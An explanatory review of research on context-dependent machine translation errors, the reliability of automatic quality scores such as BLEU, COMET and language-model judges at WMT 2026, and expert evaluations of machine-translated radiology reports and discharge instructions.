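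Each model may have a fixed leaning for each sentence, which the earlier pronoun merely shifts up or down. Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation statistically and found that the share of sentence pairs whose answers did not fit it ranged from 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4. However, this share can change with the order of the options. For GPT-OSS, it was more than a quarter when the masculine option came first and 3% when the feminine option did.

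The experiment did not involve translation, and the models were fairly small. It had no human comparison group, so we don't know how much the same sentence would sway people. But a translator into Spanish or German must also choose a gender for "the mechanic". If translation models behave similarly, adding neighbouring sentences could replace an error based on stereotypes with one based on whoever was mentioned last.

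### When the earlier mention is far away

In most contrastive items, the deciding word is one sentence back, but in a real document it can be much further away. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Discourse Dependency*, propose a way to measure this distance automatically from the source text, before translation.

Their program looks for names and pronouns. For a name, it counts the sentences back to the first time the name appeared. For a pronoun, it finds the most recent name or noun that matches in gender and number, and counts back to that. If the match is a name, it adds that name's own distance from its first appearance. For a pronoun in sentence i that matches a name in sentence k, this gives

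d(pronoun) = (i − k) + d(name in sentence k).

The value for a sentence is the largest distance found in it. Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage of five sentences:

| Sentence | Name, noun or pronoun | Earlier mention | Distance | Value for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. John arrived. | John | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2. He looked tired. | he | John, sentence 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The manager greeted him. | the manager | none | 0 | |
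| | him | John, sentence 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. John smiled. | John | John, sentence 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. She offered him coffee. | she | the manager, sentence 3 | 2 | |
| | him | John, sentence 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 |

The last line also shows a weakness. A reader can tell who "him" is from "John smiled", one sentence earlier, but the value is 4 because the program counts back to John's first appearance. In one of the study's news examples, a sentence gets a value of 12 only because it names the Boeing 737 MAX, which the article first mentioned 12 sentences earlier.

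Kim and colleagues treat a high value as proof that a sentence needs distant context, but it may show only that the sentence mentions someone or something introduced much earlier. When they compared their values with human annotations on 80 documents, the program's value was too high for only 0.8% of segments. But the annotated distances also run to the farthest mention, so the comparison does not test whether the sentence needs that context.

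For the main experiment they used 59 English documents (fiction, news and social media) with draft translations into Korean. Korean often drops subjects and objects, and its verb endings depend on the relationship between the speakers, so a translator has to keep track of a lot. Six models revised the drafts: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B. Revising a draft makes it easier to tell a model that ignores context from one that simply translates badly. Each model worked under five conditions:

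- with no context beyond the segment itself, usually a sentence or a short paragraph
- with the five preceding segments
- with the five segments most similar in meaning, from anywhere in the document
- with a short description of the genre, the people involved and the level of formality, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and a human annotator corrected
- with the whole document

The researchers switched off the thinking modes of all six models to make the runs comparable, so the results describe how the models perform without reasoning at length before they answer.

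Four professional translators then ranked the versions, including a human professional's revision. The researchers converted the ranks to scores from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). When the distance was below about 10, the raters preferred several of the model versions to the human one. Above that, their preference for the human version grew with distance. At distances of 15 or more, the human revision scored 0.35 points higher than the model version made with the five preceding segments (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) and ranked above it in 60% of cases. Below 15, the difference was 0.05 points and could have been due to chance.

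Automatic scores did not show this. On the same segments, XCOMET, a scoring program trained on human ratings, gave the human and model versions practically the same score at every distance. Other scoring programs, including three designed for whole documents, also gave flat results. Kim and colleagues suggest that such programs learn mainly from isolated sentences, where links across sentences are rare. A hospital or agency that relied on these scores would have concluded that the models matched the professionals.

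Some of the 0.35-point gap may come from missing context rather than from models ignoring context they had, because five preceding segments will often leave out a character's first appearance. The whole-document condition is a better test of whether models use their context, because the input always included the earlier mention. At almost every distance, raters liked the whole-document versions less than those made with five segments, although the whole document required 40 to 84 times as much input as the segment alone. XCOMET scores again differed from the raters' judgments and were higher for the whole-document versions.

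In one example, a fantasy story refers to a non-binary character called Ivory as "they", 54 sentences after the earliest mention that the program found. HyperCLOVA X used a Korean plural pronoun in all five conditions, as if several people were speaking. The human reviser wrote "Ivory" instead. When given the five preceding segments, the model also spelled Prince Aquilo's name in two ways in consecutive segments, although the draft it was revising had spelled it consistently. With the whole document, it spelled the name consistently but still mistranslated the pronoun for Ivory.

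Other features of the study call for caution about the size of the effect. The researchers selected for rating the documents whose results differed most across the five conditions, so difficult segments were over-represented. They excluded as failures any outputs that differed too much from the comparison text, which removed 27% of Gemini 3 Flash's outputs. The raters agreed with one another only moderately. An English–Chinese repeat used only automatic scores, which could not detect the problem in this study.

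### Whole documents in health education

Merx and colleagues found that giving a model the whole document is still worth the money in some conditions. They built a collection of 2,978 documents from the World Health Organization's former online courses, with professional translations into more than 20 languages. The courses were behind a login page, so models are less likely to have seen the translations in training. For the experiment, they used a course on hand hygiene in nine languages with relatively little training text, including Albanian, Georgian, Somali and Tetun.

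The table shows how scores changed when a model translated the whole document at once rather than one sentence at a time. ChrF++ measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short character and word sequences, so a rise is an improvement. Lower scores are better on MetricX, a trained program that estimates errors.

| Model | Health: ChrF++ | Health: MetricX | Fiction: ChrF++ | Fiction: MetricX | News: ChrF++ | News: MetricX |
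|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.62 | 0.00 | +6.37 | −1.18 | +1.24 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.00 | +0.02 | +3.34 | −0.79 | −0.82 | −0.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.21 | +0.24 | +2.06 | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.13 |

In tests by Merx and colleagues, fiction gained more from context than health texts did with every model, and health texts gained on only one of the two scores. Health texts gained more than news with the two larger models on ChrF++. The fiction and news texts were in five other languages, so the type of text may not be the only reason for these differences. The results only partly support the paper's claim that context helps most in specialised fields such as health.

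The larger models' gains are still of practical interest. When translating sentence by sentence, Gemini was about as good as NLLB, the older kind of system, and it was clearly better only when given the full document. In a further analysis, another language model labelled the errors. Gemini made fewer mistranslations and used fewer wrong terms than NLLB, but it left out more, which in care instructions can matter as much as a wrong translation.

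The scores may understate the benefit. *Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2025) reports that translating a document in one pass beat translating its sentences separately, although BLEU scores were often higher for the sentence-by-sentence translations. Humans did not rate the OpenWHO translations, and Merx and colleagues say human evaluation is still needed.

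Kim's raters and Merx's scores don't necessarily conflict. Merx compared the full document with no context at all, while Kim's raters liked the full document least when it was compared with a short window just before the sentence. The studies also differed in target languages, models and task. A reasonable reading is that some context usually helps a capable model with connected text, but a much longer input may add little for a given sentence.

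### Does a model know when it needs context?

If more text sometimes helps and sometimes distracts, it might be best to let the model decide when to look at it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested this on the word "they" in Reddit comments. The task was to label each "they" as plural, as generic (any expert and "their" opinion) or as one specific person. Some comments cannot be labelled without context. In one, the writer complains of seeing "them" post on social media while ignoring a personal email, and only an earlier comment in the thread shows that "them" is a single artist.

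GPT-5 received a link to each thread and could choose whether to open it. It opened the thread for 28 of the 34 comments that Hartmann had marked as needing it. But it opened 106 threads altogether, so roughly three out of four lookups were unnecessary by his standard. When he told it to be more careful, it opened only 25 threads, 14 of them needed, and missed the other 20 that were needed.

GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when it did not look at the thread and 84% when it did. Hartmann thinks the extra text confused it, but this comparison can't establish that, because the model presumably looked when a comment was difficult, and difficult comments produce more errors anyway. A fairer comparison uses only the comments that need context. On those, GPT-5 still did worse in both runs with access to the threads than in a run without it. On the full set, however, it did better when it could ask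 for context (93.1%) than when it had none (90.7%).

The labels marking which comments need the thread are also open to question. Under the careful instructions, GPT-5 judged some of the comments labelled as needing the thread without opening it, and was right about 80% of those. Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time. Either these comments contained useful surface cues or some of them did not need the thread.

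The task was labelling, not translation, and newer models may handle it better. Kimi K3, which could also choose whether to search, reached 94.5%, the best result of any model in the study. But GPT-5 was not good at deciding whether to search, and a translation system that fetches a patient's record when it seems useful would have to make the same kind of decision.

### How often such cases come up, and what they cost

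To estimate the error rate in ordinary work from a failure rate on test items, we need to know how many ordinary sentences resemble those items. In a hypothetical example, a system gets 3% of context-dependent pronouns wrong. In 1,000 sentences, it would make 3 such errors if a tenth of the sentences contained one of these pronouns, and 30 if all of them did. None of the tests measures how common such sentences are in discharge notes or court papers.

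Kim and colleagues come closest, with counts for the 849 segments in their English–Korean set. For 44.5% of segments the distance was zero, meaning that no name or pronoun in them pointed back to an earlier sentence. A quarter had a distance of 15 or more. The type of text made a very large difference:

| Type of text | Segments with distance zero | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 62.3% | 3.8 |
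| News | 28.9% | 9.7 |
| Fiction | 13.1% | 52.8 |

A one-page instruction sheet might resemble the social media posts, and a long witness statement the fiction, but nobody has measured this. The measure also covers only names and pronouns, which leaves out most of the kinds of context a translator needs. For example, the two senses of "hold" in the kidney instruction don't affect its value.

Contrastive tests also give every error the same weight. A French reader who sees *le* where *la* belongs will probably still understand that the writer was happy to see the river. Turning Ivory into several people may briefly puzzle a reader of a fantasy story. The same error in a translated asylum statement could turn one attacker into a group, and an official might then treat the applicant's accounts as inconsistent.

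## Studies of the automatic scores that stand in for quality

A contrastive test checks one kind of error. To find out whether a system has improved overall, developers usually compute automatic scores for thousands of its translations. The best known of these scores, BLEU, dates from 2002 and is based on counting the words and short phrases that a translation shares with human reference translations.

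### Counting matching words

The software compares the machine's output with a reference translation. It works out what share of the words in the output also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, so that words in the right order earn more than the same words scrambled. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

B is a penalty below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. People usually multiply the result by 100.

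In an invented example, the reference has 20 words: "Both knees hurt, but the scan found a tear in one of them, so we will operate on the right." One system's only error is writing "a scan" instead of "the scan", and another's is writing "left" instead of "right". Each output matches the reference in 19 of 20 words, so simple word overlap gives both 95%, though only the second error could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong knee.

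BLEU rates the dangerous output higher. The wrong article is in the middle of a clause, where it spoils two pairs of words, three triples and four sequences of four. "Left" comes at the end and spoils one of each. Leaving punctuation aside, the scores are:

| Error | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" for "the" | 19/20 | 17/19 | 15/18 | 13/17 | 86 |
| "left" for "right" | 19/20 | 18/19 | 17/18 | 16/17 | 95 |

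The order could be reversed in another sentence, because only the position of the words matters here. BLEU also gives a correct translation, such as "both knees are painful", a lower score when its words differ from the reference.

### Learning from human ratings

COMET, a family of trained scoring programs, was meant to handle paraphrases. A neural network turns the source text, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, and a smaller network computes a score from them. Developers train the program on translations that people have already rated, adjusting it until its scores are close to the raters' scores. "Hurt" and "are painful" produce similar lists, so a paraphrase lowers the score only slightly. How much the score drops when the output says "left" instead of "right" depends on how often the training examples contained similar errors and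 how severely the raters penalized them.

A clinic that translates a new note has no reference translation to compare it with. Quality estimation programs therefore use only the source text and the output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) explain in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* that COMETKiwi, the version of COMET made for this purpose, was trained to predict a rating for the whole sentence and to mark the wrong words.

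### Language models as judges

A general language model can evaluate translations from a prompt, without special training. With GEMBA-MQM, a widely used prompt, the model lists the errors in a translation and rates how serious each one is. Ordinary software then adds up the penalties for those errors. With other prompts, the model gives a single score or picks the better of two translations.

FACET, the judge that Kim and colleagues built on GPT-4.1 mini, makes three requests because different errors need different evidence. The first checks for errors of meaning and includes the source. The second checks grammar and style and includes only the translated passage. The third checks that names and terms stay the same and includes the whole translated document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and a passage with errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 scores −6.

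A judge of this kind can also receive situational context. WMT is a yearly competition in which many systems translate the same texts. In 2026, each text came with additional instructions, and failure to follow them counted as an error (WMT, 2026). *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) gives the prompt for a judge that also receives the instructions and must consider how faithfully each candidate follows them. If a nurse's note came with the line "hospital instructions for a patient", the judge would have a reason to reject a translation of "hold" as "keep".

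### The human ratings behind the scores

Researchers trust an automatic score to the extent that it agrees with human ratings, so it matters how people produce those ratings. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A common scheme takes off one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In the knee example, it would take off one point for the wrong article and five for "left". In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark each error as minor or major, without a category, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100.

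Both protocols depend on the annotator realising how an error would affect the reader, and on what the annotator has available to compare. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of MQM in which annotators mark two translations of the same text side by side. WMT adopted a similar idea for ESA in 2026.

Individual raters differ a good deal. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale of 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. When Tencent's own model judge, TransRubric, scored each translation ten times, the average was 3.3 points. The judge was therefore more consistent than the group of annotators, but not necessarily more accurate, because it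 can repeat the same mistake each time.

### What happens when the links between sentences break

In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) damaged translations on purpose to test whether these scores can detect errors that show up only across sentences. They took documents of about 11 sentences on average, which Gemini 1.5 Pro and the weaker Aya 23 had translated from English into French, Spanish and German. In some copies they removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences.

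In other copies, GPT-4o mini changed only individual words, and the changes were meant to leave each sentence acceptable by itself. It switched verbs from one past tense to another, replaced conjunctions with near-synonyms, or replaced one use of a repeated term with a different word. For example, one French article used *crise* twice for "crisis", and in the damaged copy the second became *tourmente* (turmoil). The researchers had also planned to swap the gender of pronouns but found too few suitable cases.

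A score passes an item if it is better for the original than for the damaged copy, so guessing would pass 50% of items. Dahan and colleagues computed each score on a window of one, three, six or nine sentences. They moved the window through the document one sentence at a time and averaged the results.

When the text was scored one sentence at a time, nearly all the scores passed 90% to 100% of the items with missing, repeated or shuffled sentences, but they did much worse on items with changed words. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for single sentences and the second is for windows of nine sentences. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in the output with those of the words in the reference, and MetricX-24 is a version of the MetricX program.

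| Score | Texts it uses besides the output | Repeated terms | Tenses | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Reference | 79% → 79% | 66% → 68% | 77% → 76% |
| MetricX-24 | Source and reference | about 82%, then lower | 67% → 74% | about 50% → 62% |
| COMET | Source and reference | 64% → 56% | about 50% throughout | about 50% throughout |
| COMETKiwi | Source | 38% → 58% | 32% → 52% | 34% → 50% |

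BERTScore apparently does best on repeated terms, because a changed term no longer matches the reference translation. Its result is the same with one sentence as with nine, even though one sentence alone can't show that a term has changed since an earlier one. Dahan and colleagues found that the reference translations contained the original wording in 56% of the repeated-term cases and the replacement in only 4.5%. A good synonym would therefore have lowered the score in the same way.

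A reference can therefore raise a score's results on a test of coherence without making the score sensitive to coherence, and a developer could easily mistake the better results for sensitivity. COMET's 64% on repeated terms probably has the same cause, since the figure dropped as a larger window diluted the effect of a single word.

COMETKiwi scores translations without a reference translation. On single sentences, it rated the damaged copy higher than the intact one about two times out of three. More context raised its accuracy only to about the level of guessing. A hospital that screened its translated notes with COMETKiwi would learn almost nothing about whether terms and tenses were consistent.

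Larger windows make some errors easier to detect and others harder. A changed term or tense can be detected only by comparing sentences, but a missing sentence is easiest to detect when the program checks one position at a time, because the good sentences in a larger window raise the score. Windows of three sentences were the best compromise. GEMBA-MQM, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, went from 55% to 65% on repeated terms when the window grew from one sentence to three. On missing sentences, it rose from about 90% to 93% with three-sentence windows, then fell to 75% with nine.

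Dahan and colleagues conclude that none of the scores captures coherence across a document. That is hard to dispute for COMETKiwi and BERTScore, but a little harsh on MetricX-24, which did improve with context on tenses and conjunctions. Some of the changes also did little harm. Many French readers would accept *tourmente* as a way to avoid repeating *crise*, so a score that stays the same after this change may be right. For Aya 23, however, the changed tenses often spoiled the sentence itself, since only 54% of those sentences were still acceptable on their own.

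False alarms were also common. When the researchers split a long sentence into two at a comma, which should do no harm, BLEU and BERTScore fell in at least 95% of cases. COMET fell more often as the window grew, from 76% of cases to 89%. The test set also leaves out words whose meaning depends on the rest of the document, so it cannot show how these scores would change if a translation used "keep" for "hold".

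### Longer texts, fewer reported errors

*Same evaluation, more tokens*, a study from Amazon, found similar trouble with longer windows. Domhan and Zhu gave language models the same translations in three forms: short segments of about 100 tokens (counting source and translation), whole documents of about 500, and bundles of five unrelated documents totalling about 2,700. The text contained the same errors each time, so a reliable judge should have listed the same ones.

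The models listed far fewer errors when the input was long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens when given a whole document, but a total of about 1,000 when given the same document in separate segments. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models learned to keep answers short, since 99% of the replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations were under 516 tokens. An answer of that length is too short to list every error in a long document.

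Some models' judgements also became less useful. For every pair of translation systems, the researchers checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the human MQM annotations. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human ranking on 82% of pairs with whole documents and 73% with bundles. Giving the models sample annotations of about the same length as the test text hardly helped.

Supplying the whole document and asking about one sentence at a time did help. With this method, DeepSeek-V3 reached 85% on documents and 87% on bundles, though the bundles took more than three times as long to process. A judge that goes through the translation sentence by sentence has nothing to mark when the translator has left a sentence out, and this gap matters for care instructions. Domhan and Zhu recommend further training on human annotations where possible. A version of GPT-4o trained this way reported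 fewer errors than the other models but still ranked systems well, so some of the errors they listed may have been trivial or wrong.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write longer lists. The problem is easy to test for by running the judge on a whole document, then on its parts, and comparing the number of errors it reports.

### When a score becomes the target

Developers also use scores to produce translations. In re-ranking, a system writes several candidate translations of a text, a scoring program rates each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, picks the candidate most similar on average to the others. UvA-MT, the University of Amsterdam's entry at WMT in 2026, used models to compare candidates in pairs. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order and length of the two texts, presumably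 because the developers expected both to affect the result.

Scores can also be used earlier, during training. Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025), in *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, trained a model on preferences between translations and also used quality scores to choose its final output. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* covers Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a system towards the ratings of a quality estimation program. Human evaluators confirmed that the translations had improved, so training towards a score can improve the translations as well as their scores.

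However, the score will usually exaggerate the gain. Suppose a score is the sum of a translation's true quality and a random error, and that the two vary independently and by the same amount. If the highest-scoring of 32 candidates is chosen, on average half of its lead over the average candidate will come from quality and half from error. Averaging over thousands of texts does not remove this bias, because the selection favours candidates whose errors raise their scores every time. A system that writes only one translation does not benefit from this bias, so comparing the two systems is unfair if the evaluators use the same score that selected the candidates, or a similar one.

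Selecting translations by automatic score can also favour particular errors. In tests by Dahan and colleagues, COMETKiwi gave higher scores to versions with changed terms and tenses than to the unchanged versions. A system that used it to re-rank single sentences could therefore choose the less coherent version more often than it would at random.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the WMT organisers ranked the entries by automatic scores, warned that the list might favour systems that used re-ranking, and said that human ratings would replace it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with human ratings for about half of the pairs. According to the translation software company Lingohub, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, reached the top group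 in 14 of the 16 pairs that people judged.

In earlier years, automatic scores had also helped to decide which systems people would evaluate, so a good system with a poor score might never have reached a human rater. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would now rate every entry. WMT (2026) called the new side-by-side evaluation one of the year's largest changes. To keep the cost down, the organisers planned to show raters fewer and fewer translations from systems that were doing badly. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the results paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", in the conference programme.

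### Which systems moved in 2026

FACET's automatic ranking can be compared with the human one because its developers published the results before the human ratings came out. *Best LLM for translation* (2026), from the comparison site LLM Reference, gives average human ranks for 11 systems that FACET also scored. The human ranking included more systems, so the averages are on different scales. The numbers in brackets give each system's place among these 11.

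| System | Average rank, FACET | Average rank, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5 (3) | 4.8 (1) |
| Lumen | 4.5 (1) | 6.8 (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 (2) | 8.6 (3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4 (4) | 17.5 (4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 (5) | 22.0 (5) |
| Command A+ | 16.9 (6) | 26.0 (6) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 17.3 (7) | 29.3 (7) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.4 (8) | 32.1 (8) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 22.4 (9) | 35.1 (9) |
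| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.6 (11) | 39.8 (10) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.2 (10) | 41.5 (11) |

The argument for automatic scores is strong. A small 2025 model, with no reference translations and no training for the task, ranked six of the 11 systems exactly where human raters did. It scored several hundred thousand passages in each run, far more than any team of annotators could read. Developers who want to know whether this week's version is better than last week's have no practical alternative to automatic scores.

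FACET's ranking differs from people's for the top systems, which are the ones buyers are most likely to be choosing between. FACET scored Lumen and GPT-5.5 well above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but people ranked Gemini first. The title of Lumen's paper mentions "quality-aware training", which would fit the pattern of a system that automatic scores rate too highly. FACET also runs on a model from the company that made GPT-5.5, which could have affected the ranking too. One comparison isn't enough to separate these explanations.

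Tencent's results suggest that the choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In these tests, TransRubric averaged the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. Among 14 models that reasoned before they translated, it ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first and Claude Opus 5.5 fourth. With a different prompt and GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fourth. The top five scores from GPT-OSS 120B were within a point of each other, so the reversal may mean little, but neither ranking is safe to quote without naming the judge.

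FACET also gave odd results for human translators. Machine translations that people had post-edited had the best average rank of all, 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The two averages cover different languages, but in Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, which included both kinds of text, the post-edited versions came first and the translations from scratch fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that the post-edited text may have been more polished, or that the judge may penalise translations that depart from the structure of the source. Such a penalty would be a serious fault in medicine, where a translator may need to recast a sentence so that a patient can follow it.

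### What an average says about one document

Automatic scores agree with people on rankings partly because random errors cancel out when scores are averaged. Averaging over 1,000 documents reduces a typical error of 15 points per document to about half a point, but the score for one patient's document is still typically off by 15 points.

The 2026 WMT evaluation of automatic scores measured their agreement with people on both systems and individual translations. The table uses figures that *Hy-MT3* quotes from the findings paper by Lavie and colleagues. The first column shows how well each score agreed with people about which of two systems was better, where 1 is perfect. The second shows how strongly differences in score between individual translations correlated with differences in their human ratings. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, and chrF counts sequences of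 characters.

| Score | Agreement on systems | Correlation on single segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi (2022 version) | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The two judges did best even though they had no reference translations, so good scoring is possible without them. Simple counting ranked systems better than COMET, possibly because of how the references were made. According to WMT (2026), they were machine output that people had post-edited or software had selected, which may have made word overlap more informative than usual.

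A correlation of 0.736 means that the score accounts for about 54% of the variation in the human ratings (0.736 squared). Some of the rest is disagreement among the raters, which no score could predict. In Tencent's comparison with ten annotators, TransRubric picked the better of two translations of the same text 60% of the time. The annotators averaged 55%, even though experts had built the standard they were judged against from the annotators' own scores. When translations are this close in quality, neither a person's rating nor a program's is a good basis for trusting a particular text.

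Kim and colleagues ran FACET with and without the check for consistent names and terms. The check changed the scores of 10% of the passages but did not change the ranking of the systems. A buyer who looked only at the ranking could not tell whether FACET had included the check.

Rare but dangerous errors have little effect on an average score. Suppose one discharge note in 100 contains a critical error that lowers its score from 95 to 45. The average falls by half a point, as it would if every note read slightly less smoothly. The note's score may not drop at all, as the study of English–Korean documents found for errors that depended on distant sentences.

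For a single document, a list of suspected errors is more useful than a score, because a reviewer can check each suspected passage. An empty list is weaker evidence, especially if the judge read the whole document at once. A hospital that wants to screen translated radiology reports with software would need to know how many critical errors the software misses in reports like its own, and neither column of the table measures that.

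## Expert review of translated medical documents

Radiologists at University Hospital Heidelberg tested this kind of screening on their own reports. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) removed the patients' details from 310 German reports from June and July 2025 and translated them into English with DeepL, a commercial translation service, on 27 January 2026. They submitted each report whole, with default settings and no glossary. The reports covered ten kinds of imaging and had a median length of 136 words.

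Eight radiologists, six of them still in training, compared the translations with the German. They rated each one from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and corrected any wording they thought was wrong. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each read another 35 that no one else did, for a total of 520 evaluations. They rated the translation good or excellent in 65.2% of the evaluations and poor or unusable in 11.2%.

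### Errors in readable reports

German radiologists write *Mehrsklerosierung* when a structure, usually bone, looks denser than it should. DeepL translated this as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the brain and spinal cord. The terms look alike because *mehr* means "more" and the German name of the disease is *Multiple Sklerose*, but a German doctor would not confuse them. A doctor abroad who reads only the English translation might add a serious diagnosis to the patient's record.

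In another report, an interphalangeal joint, which lies between two bones of the same finger or toe, was translated as a metatarsophalangeal joint, where a toe meets the foot. Changes in the brain's white matter became "medullary changes". This last error is probably the clearest contextual one. German uses *Mark* for bone marrow and for the inner part of organs such as the kidney, and *Marklager* for white matter, so "medullary" is a possible reading, but the wrong one for a brain scan.

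Abbreviations were another frequent problem, and often several readers corrected the same one. Seibold and colleagues also compared how five translation systems handled the 30 shared reports. The systems repeatedly made errors in abbreviations, terminology, anatomy and diagnoses. More rarely, they confused left and right, lost negations or gave wrong follow-up advice. The main paper gives examples of dangerous errors but not the share of reports that contained one, so the 65.2% can't be turned into an estimate of risk.

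### Ratings and corrections

The readers hardly agreed on which translations were good. Seibold and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement among readers of the same report, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the ratings across reports. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.078, so the disagreement among readers was about 92% of what shuffling would produce. Alpha may be low partly because most of the translations were similar in quality, which left few differences for readers to agree on.

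The readers seemed to agree much more on corrections, with an average BLEU score of 83.0 between pairs of their corrected versions, partly because they all started from the same draft and could leave most of it alone. This raises the score whether or not they agree. If two readers of a 136-word report each replaced five words, scattered through the text, and had no correction in common, the BLEU score between their versions would still be about 81.

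Several readers often changed the same phrase, which is a better sign of agreement, although they did not always choose the same replacement. This supports the paper's claim that corrections are more useful than ratings for checking quality.

### Screening reports with software

In the main analysis of automatic screening, the researchers counted a report as needing review if at least one of its eight readers had rated it poor or unusable. This applied to 18 of the 30 shared reports.

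They measured success by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of reports needing review that a method would catch against the share of other reports it would flag by mistake. The AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen report that needs review as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

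The AUC was between 0.51 and 0.65 for every automatic method, including BLEU, COMET without a reference translation, and two language models used as judges (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1). The 18 reports in one group and 12 in the other form 216 pairs. Guessing would put about 108 of them in the right order, and the best method ordered about 141 correctly. With so few reports, even that result could be due to chance.

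This result is only weak evidence that hospitals cannot screen translations automatically, because the readers' low ratings were so inconsistent. If each reader had given a low rating to 11% of the reports at random, about 18 of the 30 would have received at least one low rating, and about 7 would have received two or more. The actual numbers were 18 and 8, so the low ratings may have been mostly noise. Even the amount of text that the readers had changed poorly predicted which reports they rated low.

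The language models did better under a stricter definition, which required low ratings from at least two readers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an AUC of 0.79 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.77, while none of the older scores exceeded 0.64. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 0.60 to 0.96, so its true performance could range from modest to excellent. Newer versions of both models were out by the time the study appeared.

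The researchers also trained a small model to predict which passages a radiologist would edit. They split each report into overlapping windows of 16 tokens and represented the German and English text as lists of numbers. They trained the model on the 280 reports with a single reader and on artificial errors such as swapped sides, altered numbers and lost negations. On the 601 windows in the 30 shared reports, the model had an AUC of 0.731 for identifying passages that at least six of the eight readers had edited. This means that it ranked a passage edited by fewer readers above one of these passages about a quarter of the time.

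This model had a different task with a more reliable label, so the figures of 0.731 and 0.65 do not show that it is the better screen. On whole reports, its output correlated with the number of readers who had made corrections as strongly as Claude Sonnet 4's ratings did (0.489 for both, ignoring the sign). Its advantage is that it shows a reviewer where to look. The test conditions were favourable, because the training and test reports came from the same hospital, readers and translation service. Seibold and colleagues call the model a research tool and say that studies still need to test whether the marks save time or prevent missed errors.

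### Discharge instructions

A radiologist who doubts a translated report can ask the hospital that sent it, but a patient reading translated instructions at home is less likely to ask and may be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

The early studies tested versions of Google Translate that are now several years old. In the 2019 sample by Khoong and colleagues, it translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) asked 20 volunteers, who spoke seven languages between them, to judge 20 simple instructions each. The translations kept the meaning in 82.5% of the 400 judgements. The figure ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian, though only two volunteers spoke Armenian.

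In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on instructions that clinicians had typed for real patients in the second half of 2024. They improved the prompt on small batches of these, then had the model translate 100 more into Spanish. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters rated the translations on completeness, fluency, meaning, severity of errors and overall quality. The average ratings were between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5.

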